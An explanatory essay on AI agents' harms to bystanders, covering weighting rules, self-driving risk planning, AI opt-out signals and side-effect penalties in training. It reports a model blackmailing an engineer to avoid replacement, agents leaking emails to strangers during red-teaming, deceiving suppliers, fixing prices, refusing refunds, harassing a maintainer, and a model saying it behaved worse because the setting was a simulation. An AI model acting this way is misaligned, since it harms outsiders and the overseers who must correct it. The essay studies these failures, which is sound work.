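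All these rules count an hour the same no matter who loses it. A rule could instead give more weight to people who would find it harder to leave. Suppose each person's weight is 0.2 plus 0.1 for every hour they would lose by leaving. The ten colleagues, who would each lose 4 hours by changing teams, get a weight of 0.6. Their weighted loss is 6 hours, so the agent must stop. If changing teams took half an hour, their weight would be 0.25, their weighted loss would be 2.5 hours, and the agent could continue.

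The rule uses these weights because captive people cannot protect themselves. In the earlier example, the agent spares the five colleagues who could easily leave. The other five would lose 7.5 hours by leaving, so each gets a weight of 0.95. Taking 2 hours from each of them then counts as 9.5 hours in total, and the rule forbids it even though nobody would have left.

A colleague whose visa ties her to the job loses no more than her neighbour when both spend an hour looking for a room. If the agent measured everyone's losses correctly, weighting those losses equally would be enough to count the harm. Giving her losses extra weight makes more sense as protection against the agent's mistakes and indifference, since she has little power to correct it when it underestimates them. If she had a reliable way to object, much of the case for the extra weight would disappear.

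People can also exaggerate how long leaving would take, because only they know the true figure. Suppose it would really take each colleague 2 hours. Each then has a weight of 0.4, their total weighted loss is 4 hours, and the agent may continue. One colleague can stop the agent by claiming that leaving would take her 12 hours, which raises her weight to 1.4 and the total to 5 hours. The employer can make leaving look easier than it is by announcing a simple transfer scheme and then rejecting everyone who applies.

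To check people's claims that they cannot leave, the agent would have to collect the same personal information it would need to identify those people itself. A rule could instead set weights by type of place, high for workplaces, hospitals and public pavements, and low for a shop with a competitor next door. These weights would be wrong for some individuals, but nobody could inflate their own, and the agent would not have to read anyone's personnel file. The California court in Tunkl's case took a similar approach to hospitals.

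### How self-driving cars share out risk

The most developed rules of this kind are for self-driving cars, which endanger pedestrians and cyclists who cannot realistically avoid traffic. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, produced 20 rules. The rule on unavoidable accidents forbids a car to choose between people by features such as age or gender. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Finally, it forbids people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved, so a car may not swerve onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its passengers.

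This gives bystanders strong protection in an emergency, but most driving decisions aren't made in emergencies. When a car passes a cyclist, for example, the amount of room it leaves shifts a little risk from one person to another.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for these decisions. The car generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each path creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

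R = p × H

Harm, H, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how suddenly the crash would change a person's or vehicle's speed (Δv) and where the impact would fall:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Mass makes a large difference. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the planner's formula for Δv gives about 34 km/h for the pedestrian and less than 2 km/h for the car. The planner does not account for property damage or personal characteristics such as age and gender.

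It then applies five principles. One is a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path above the cap only if no acceptable path exists, so it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. Three others form a weighted sum:

J = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M

B is the average risk to all road users, E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Each w is a weight. The car adds penalties for delay and discomfort, takes the path with the lowest total and then plans again. If every path exceeds the cap, it considers only risk.

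The fifth principle, responsibility, reduces the weight on risks to people who helped create the danger. This is partly to prevent gaming, since pedestrians who know that a car will always stop may step out in front of it. Geisslinger and colleagues never let the discount reach 100 percent, because the car would then ignore the risk to a reckless pedestrian entirely. Motor vehicles get a small discount even when their drivers do nothing wrong, because their mass makes them dangerous to others.

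The term for equality can make the planner choose a path that is worse for someone and better for nobody than another available path. Suppose, in invented units, that one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 3, while another gives both a risk of 3. If the terms have equal weights and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the first path scores 2 for average risk plus 2 for inequality, and the second scores 3 plus 0. The planner picks the second because its total is lower. Philosophers call this levelling down, and a planner could avoid it by first discarding any such path.

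Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting its principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. In the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about as much risk as under the selfish planner, while other road users faced significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the accidents that occurred, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, so its value against pedestrians who exploit cautious cars is untested.

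The researchers left the final weights and the cap for society to decide. Researchers are still studying whose risk a car should minimise. Risk-based planning typically considers potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, but *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

A scheduling agent cannot copy most of this, because no database records how much harm it does someone to go without a meeting room. It could copy the idea of weighting people by how much risk they bring to others. A car's sensors can detect that a lorry is heavy, and an office system can record whose agents take the most rooms, but neither can measure how hard it would be for someone to leave.

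### Refusals that software can read

An agent would have less to estimate if people could refuse in advance, in a form it could read. Websites have been able to do something like this since the 1990s with robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to leave certain pages alone. The lines `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /family-photos/` ask every crawler to stay out of one folder. A crawler can ignore the request and fetch the photos anyway.

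The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signals for expressing preferences about AI use. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, August 2026 draft) covers two uses of a file, search and the training of AI models. A publisher could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse training but allow search. If two statements conflict, the refusal applies by default. The draft lets recipients decide whether to follow these preferences, and warns that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

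The IETF working group has had trouble agreeing on even this modest standard. An earlier draft by Keller and Thomson (2025) listed reasons that might justify ignoring a refusal, such as making captions for people with disabilities, preserving historical web pages or detecting harmful uploads. The August 2026 version no longer takes a position on which reasons could justify this. According to the group's minutes from March, it had removed many contentious terms but was making little progress between meetings. The IETF's status page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gave August 2026 as the target for finishing, but the draft from that month states that it does not reflect the group's consensus.

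Even a clear refusal is hard to enforce if an agent looks like an ordinary customer. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this, and repeated the refusal afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. A label showing that an AI agent was active would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification. Amazon sued in November under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

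A federal appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained that the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions back, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore thought it was probably the user who accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using the assistant.

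Judge Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as causing harm, or whether the answer would change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. Amazon could still restrict agents through the terms its customers accept. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

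Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also started blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself either, so Amazon evidently has other ways of spotting an agent, which a small shop might not have.

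Amazon is a counterparty with its own AI shopping products, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. The court thought blocking Perplexity's assistant would reduce consumer choice. Requiring agents to obey every refusal would help large companies as well as vulnerable people, so a rule might reasonably give more weight to a person's objection to being recorded than to a shop's objection to competition.

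The people with the strongest reasons to refuse often have no way to signal it. A website's operator controls its robots.txt file, so the file doesn't help someone who appears in another person's photos. The IETF draft has no category for booking a room, recording a conversation or blocking a pavement. A pedestrian could wear a badge signalling that cameras shouldn't record her, but a camera would have to detect her to read it, and the badge might make her easier to track. Even established signals often fail. ITPro reports that 87 percent of American websites ignored users' opt-out signals, up from 81 percent before Google changed a setting in June, but it gives no source for the figures.

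### A sample clause

For the ten colleagues, the employer could write a rule that does not depend on their sending a signal. The clause below, including its limits, is invented for illustration. It would stop the agent as it works now. But if moving the bookings that the manager doesn't mind moving cut the colleagues' total loss to 4 hours, as in the earlier example, each would lose only 24 minutes and the manager could keep all 5 hours.

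1. **Who is affected.** Before making regular bookings, the agent identifies everyone who is likely to lose time, money, privacy or access to a room. It includes groups whose members it cannot name, such as visitors from other departments.
2. **Whether they can avoid it.** If two options suit the user equally well, the agent takes the one that burdens others less. If people can avoid the effect only by leaving their job or team, or by giving up a service they need, all the office's agents together may take no more than 30 minutes a month from any one of them. No agent may take more time from other people in total than it saves its user.
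3. **Reversibility.** If the agent cannot undo an action within one working day, it first gets approval from the office coordinator, who must not be someone who benefits from the action.
4. **Notice.** At least five working days before regular bookings start, the agent sends one plain message explaining what it will do, for whom, how much time others may lose and how to object. Silence does not count as consent.
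5. **Objections.** Anyone affected may object to the coordinator at any time without giving a reason. The agent pauses the disputed bookings and does not tell the user who objected. The coordinator decides within two working days whether to change, end or resume them, and a repeated objection pauses them again only if something has changed.

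## How do current agents treat people they do not work for?

Even a well-written clause about bystanders works only if the agent can tell its user from other people and respond sensibly when someone objects. In tests and real incidents since late 2025, agents have often failed to do one or both.

### Requests from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer's files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also write to it.

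The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners if the requests did not look harmful. One gave a researcher a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. This harmed both the owner and everyone who had written to that address. In a staged test with an invented owner, another agent gave a stranger emails containing a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. The people who wrote such emails could not have stopped the agent, because they were not part of the conversation and would learn of the leak only if somebody told them.

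People who knew what an agent had done could at least object. One agent posted an account of its first week online, naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent offered to remove the name. The researcher was testing how far the agent would go, and rejected that offer and every larger one. The agent deleted its stored notes about all the researchers, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It stayed after its owner said it could.

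An agent that gives way to whoever complains hardest serves bystanders poorly as a group, because one person's objection can deprive the others of the service. This is a good reason to send objections to a human coordinator, as the sample clause does, rather than let the agent settle them.

Shapira and colleagues blame many of these failures on the lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom an agent serves, whom else it may affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. They did refuse requests to forge the sender of an email, edit stored emails directly or pass a malicious message to other agents. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Newer versions of both models have since come out.

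### Suppliers, rivals and customers

Business simulations are better for measuring how often agents mistreat others, because researchers can run them many times and compare what the agents wrote with what happened. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

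*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents from 20 Arena runs with 13 models. It counted an email as misaligned if it made a false factual claim, manipulated or threatened the recipient, or proposed fixing prices. A language model classified the emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. About 325 emails, or 12.6 percent, were misaligned, and false claims were the most common kind. The agents had been told to run the business profitably, but had not been told to deceive anyone or given any guidance on how to treat others.

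Agents behaved worse under pressure. When stock was low, they had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, equivalent to a rise from 12.6 percent of the time to about 19 percent. Agents that had received a misaligned email also had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one. These are correlations, so something else may explain them. A model's performance did not predict how often it misbehaved.

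The agents treated simulated suppliers no better than rivals. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought from no one else, although it had also ordered from competitors, and got a 40 percent discount. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 invented a lower quote from another distributor. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers six solo runs per model and four Arena games, reports that these three newer models also deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

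Price-fixing harms customers who never see the emails arranging it. In one Arena run, Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude.

Newer models have not become steadily kinder. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than its predecessors. Less than two weeks later, the company found that Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier models' behaviour.

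Customers who wanted refunds rarely got them. Opus 4.6's list of its successful strategies for the year included refusing refunds, with an estimated saving of hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs. A real customer who is owed $2 can complain or buy snacks elsewhere, but pursuing the refund would take more time than it is worth. An agent scored only on its bank balance therefore has little reason to pay.

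Models may treat real customers better than simulated ones. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs told a conference held by AI Engineer (2026) that models behave differently in simulation. Andon Labs has since tested three models on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they ran 15 businesses for 77 hours. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. These rules protected strangers, so the test can't show how the models would have treated strangers without them.

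### A refund that was never coming

An agent working for a customer can also burden other people. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. They could read the live web, but their emails went to simulated recipients.

Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to the local MP's office and 18 to councillors. If the MP's staff spent five minutes on each of those 50 emails, they would spend more than four hours on one train ticket. They could block the sender, but might then miss a genuine problem from the same constituent. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a mother's illness, a private family matter, and falsely said it was why the claim was late. Three of the six assistants threatened court proceedings.

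This is how an agent behaves when it is loyal only to its user and the user has asked for something impossible. A human assistant would probably have been embarrassed enough to give up.

### The maintainer who rejected an agent's code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change submitted by an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name.

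In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. He spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he already knew how such agents worked, which most people in his position would not. He could do little else, because he did not know who ran the agent and so could not ask them to take the post down. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

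The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh recounts on his blog, The Shamblog, that the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a programming "God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole.

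Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. One reason is that, according to records on The Shamblog, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence about what the operator had told it to do. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent, which has stopped posting on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code.

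### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own email accounts work together towards goals. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

The agents in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, according to its summary of the week, which Claude wrote. By Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts but received only one confirmed positive response. They carefully checked that each email had been sent, which was much easier than finding out whether the recipient was glad to get it.

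One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's public records to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 found his address and wrote to him. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the email he received with just "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked the agents to confirm that they had discussed why spam is not kindness. On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first.

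Complaining took these people very little effort and worked within a day or so. But nobody could refuse the first email, and the new rule came too late for hundreds of recipients. Willison notes that agents in the village had already sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks that autumn, most containing errors or made-up information. He argues that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but accepted that the organisers should have acted sooner.

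### A robot on the kerb ramp

Most pedestrians can walk around a delivery robot that has stopped in their way, but a wheelchair user may not be able to. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road in her wheelchair when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. She later wrote in CityLab that the traffic lights were changing and she had to climb the kerb beside the ramp to get out of the road.

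She had no way to make the robot move. She complained publicly afterwards, and the university paused the trial, so her objection probably helped other people more than it helped her. A robot can usually stop safely when the way ahead is unclear, but not on the only ramp.

### Instructions, oversights and harms that seemed worth it

An agent may harm an outsider because somebody told it to. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher posing as an agent's owner claimed that a named, fictional man was planning violence, and asked the agent to warn everyone. Within minutes it emailed its contacts. A real victim might never have heard about the accusation, and if he had, he would have had to correct it with every recipient. The remedy is mostly to hold the person who gave the instruction responsible, which is difficult if that person is as hard to find as MJ Rathbun's operator.

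The AI Village emails look more like an oversight. The agents' goal required them to find out what recipients thought, but they almost entirely ignored the answer. The leaked emails and the blocked ramp were probably oversights too. More information about the people affected might have prevented these harms, provided the agent gave it some weight.

More information would not help if an agent identifies the harm and goes ahead anyway. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described one scheme as "technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", then proposed it. Anthropic reported a more extreme example in its May 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4. In a fictional company, the model read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs, even though the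 emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Nobody knows how common each cause is outside these tests. The 12.6 percent in Li and colleagues' study is a measured rate, but only for emails between competing agents in one simulated market. Real-world incidents become known when the victims have an audience, as Shambaugh and Pike did. A shopper whose refund request an agent ignores may never learn that an agent was involved. The causes can also overlap. If Shambaugh's most likely explanation is right, nobody ordered the attack on him, but the operator had given the agent a combative personality and then gave little attention to what it did.

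These experiments mostly test for lies, leaks, collusion and spam, so none of them would detect the ten colleagues' problem, which is a side effect of ordinary bookings. Researchers have studied such side effects mainly in gridworlds, which are very simple simulations where an agent moves from square to square.

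## Can agents be trained to take bystanders into account?

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn more of a numerical reward. If the scheduling agent were rewarded only for saving the manager time, it would not learn to avoid wasting the ten colleagues' time, because their lost hours would not affect its reward. Researchers have tried several ways of lowering the reward when an agent harms its surroundings or other people.

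### Penalties for side effects

Some early methods subtracted a penalty whenever the agent changed its surroundings, without considering who else was there:

total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β is the weight on the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette.

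The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In one of their gridworlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore the dish once the diner has eaten it. If the comparison is instead with how the world would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

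Their measure of d, called relative reachability, is the average fall in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

d = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

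Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still expect from goal i. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, because an agent that disabled its own off-switch would be better able to pursue its goals and harder to correct. The goals can be random, and in simple gridworlds as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. This probably works because many goals depend on the same things, so breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

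The penalty also needs the right weight. Turner and colleagues scaled the penalty so that an agent with a weight above 1 never finished its task, because finishing meant giving up all the extra goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the weight stays fixed within a given implementation and that a larger weight makes the agent more conservative.

Both methods measure only what the agent itself can still do. The scheduling agent can release a room at any time, so booking one removes almost none of its options and incurs almost no penalty, even when a colleague needs the room and cannot release it.

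### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measured the effect on others instead. Their agent finishes its task before anyone else uses the same space. It then receives its own reward plus a share of what the others can expect to achieve from there:

total reward = α₁ × (the agent's own reward) + α₂ × (the others' expected reward)

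The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. An agent with α₂ = 0 is selfish, so α₂ works much like λ in the employer's weighted sum.

Researchers tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the agent cooks with peanuts and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent with the ordinary reward leaves the mess. An agent that considers only its own future use of the kitchen spends one step wiping it, which still leaves it unsafe for the next cook. The considerate agent spends two steps disinfecting it. In another scenario, a tall agent that considers only itself puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needs an extra step to get it. The considerate agent puts the salt within reach.

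In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also tested two agents working at the same time that both need the only key to a factory. A selfish agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other agent cannot finish and scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning it lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent does it whenever α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which moves 8 points from its own score to the other's.

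More concern for others can lead to worse results. At high values of α₂, an agent in the 2022 experiments carried extra materials for the next agent. This lowered their average reward, because the next agent could have fetched the materials with no more effort. In another test, an agent that gave great weight to one person's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to walk further.

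Designers also have to decide how to combine the interests of several people. In one gridworld, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first has to choose where to leave it. If it maximises the average benefit to the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst-off, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six. Philosophers face the same kinds of choices when they weigh total benefit against individual losses.

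Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach with planning software in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defining negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

A considerate agent has to know, at least roughly, what other people want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give it a list of things people might want, with a probability for each, and acknowledge that a wrong list could lead it to do harm. They also point out that different people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent expecting a penalty when it finishes may try never to finish. In the office, somebody would have to estimate what each colleague loses when a room is taken.

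### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment can be measured without knowing what people want, because it is a measure of how much their actions determine what happens next. Suppose a colleague can ask for any of four meeting rooms. If she chooses at random and always gets the room she asks for, there are four equally likely outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the manager's agent takes two of the rooms, so that two of her requests lead to room A and the other two to room B, her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If every request leads to room A, there is only one outcome, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

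The general measure of empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting state, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict the result. If someone else draws lots to assign her a room, she could still end up in any of the four, but her request makes no difference, so her empowerment is 0. Counting only the rooms that remain possible would miss this loss.

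Empowerment also doesn't account for which outcomes people prefer. The colleague has 0 bits whether every request leads to room A or every request leaves her standing in the corridor, though she would much prefer room A. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also observe that the measure can include control over things that people have no interest in controlling.

### When helping the user disempowers a bystander

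Yang and colleagues used empowerment to study a trained assistant's effect on someone it was not helping. Their simulations have a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The user and bystander each try to reach a goal square, and when one succeeds, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant only to help the user, then measured what happened to the bystander.

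They define bystander disempowerment as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

where J_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later moments counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random. If D_B is positive, the bystander had more control with the random assistant than with the trained one.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. It concerns actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment while reducing the bystander's by at least δ_B. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one, again counting later actions slightly less. Let ε_out be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then:

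if η × δ_B > ε_out, then D_B > 0

Suppose η is 10 and each of these actions takes at least half a bit from the bystander, for a total loss of at least 5 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does gives back at most 3 bits, the bystander ends up at least 2 bits worse off. The theorem is little more than the statement that the bystander loses overall if the losses exceed the gains. The experiments were meant to find out how often that happens, which the theorem doesn't predict.

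Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant towards two goals. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, so that the user could reach as many places as possible. The other, goal inference, was to work out where the user was going and help them get there. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

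| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

These percentages show how often bystanders lost control in the simulations, and are not estimates for offices or streets. The program that generated the layouts looked for starting positions where boxes could trap the user, so the user usually needed help. The percentages also count small and large losses of control equally.

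The researchers looked closely at some of the worst layouts and found several ways in which the assistant had harmed the bystander:

- **Blocking.** An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it.
- **Omission.** A bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it would not help the user.
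- **Freezing.** An assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

Whether omission counts as harm depends on the baseline. Leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment if the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but the trapped bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The baseline also affects the last row of the table. A random assistant that can freeze people will presumably do so sometimes, which makes the trained assistant look better.

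The definition of empowerment accounts for how the trained assistant will behave over the next three steps, but the published procedure for estimating it has everyone move at random during those steps. The procedure therefore detects a box the assistant has already put in the way more reliably than a plan to put one there.

### Why the goal mattered more for capable assistants

The two training goals produced similar results for the weaker assistants. The differences of 6 and 5 percentage points in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The difference grew to 27 points when the assistant could move any box and to 69 points when it could also freeze the bystander.

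An assistant that can only push nearby boxes has few options, so it often behaves much the same whatever its goal. A more capable assistant can do more of what its goal rewards. If the goal is to get the user to one particular square, it has no reason to clear a path anywhere else, but if the goal is to let the user go anywhere, it has a reason to open up the whole grid, which also helps the bystander. An assistant that can move boxes from a distance also doesn't have to stand in anyone's way.

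The difference is clearest with freezing. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing removed this noise. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander moved at random. Because the calculation already included those movements, the assistant had less to gain by stopping them. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately.

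So making an assistant more capable did not always make it worse for bystanders. But this was because the first training goal happened to encourage actions that also benefited them. An office agent with a specific task, such as finding the manager a room at two o'clock, is closer to the goal-inference column.

### Giving the bystander equal weight

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, J_U + J_B. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts with different key and goal positions, in which a person had to pick up the key before entering the goal square. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's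 reward fell significantly.

These layouts were unusually hard on bystanders, since the user-only assistant disempowered them 96 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 56 percent in the main experiment. The results therefore show that adding the bystander to the objective can help in difficult conditions, but not how much it would help elsewhere or how much users would give up.

The sum counts both people equally, and the researchers say there is no objectively correct weight. To compute it, the assistant must know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes harder as more people are affected. The bystanders in these simulations only head for their goals. They don't complain, change their plans because they expect trouble, or organize to have the assistant switched off.

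Another approach is to let the agent keep pursuing only its own reward, but increase that reward when it behaves better. In a simulation in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent that learned only from its own reward kept choosing a fast action that caused pollution to build up. A simple subsidy led it to reduce the pollution and raised the total benefit. An employer could similarly give the scheduling agent extra reward for leaving popular rooms free. But setting the subsidy again requires estimating what the rooms are worth to everyone else.

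### Training language models on rules

Calculating empowerment is feasible on a grid of 25 squares, but quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible situations grows. Most of today's agents run on language models, which developers train differently. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the standard method. Developers collect data on which responses users prefer and train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to score highly without drifting too far from its original behaviour. The score represents the user's satisfaction, so it would reflect a manager's pleasure at getting a good room but not the preferences of the colleague who didn't get it.

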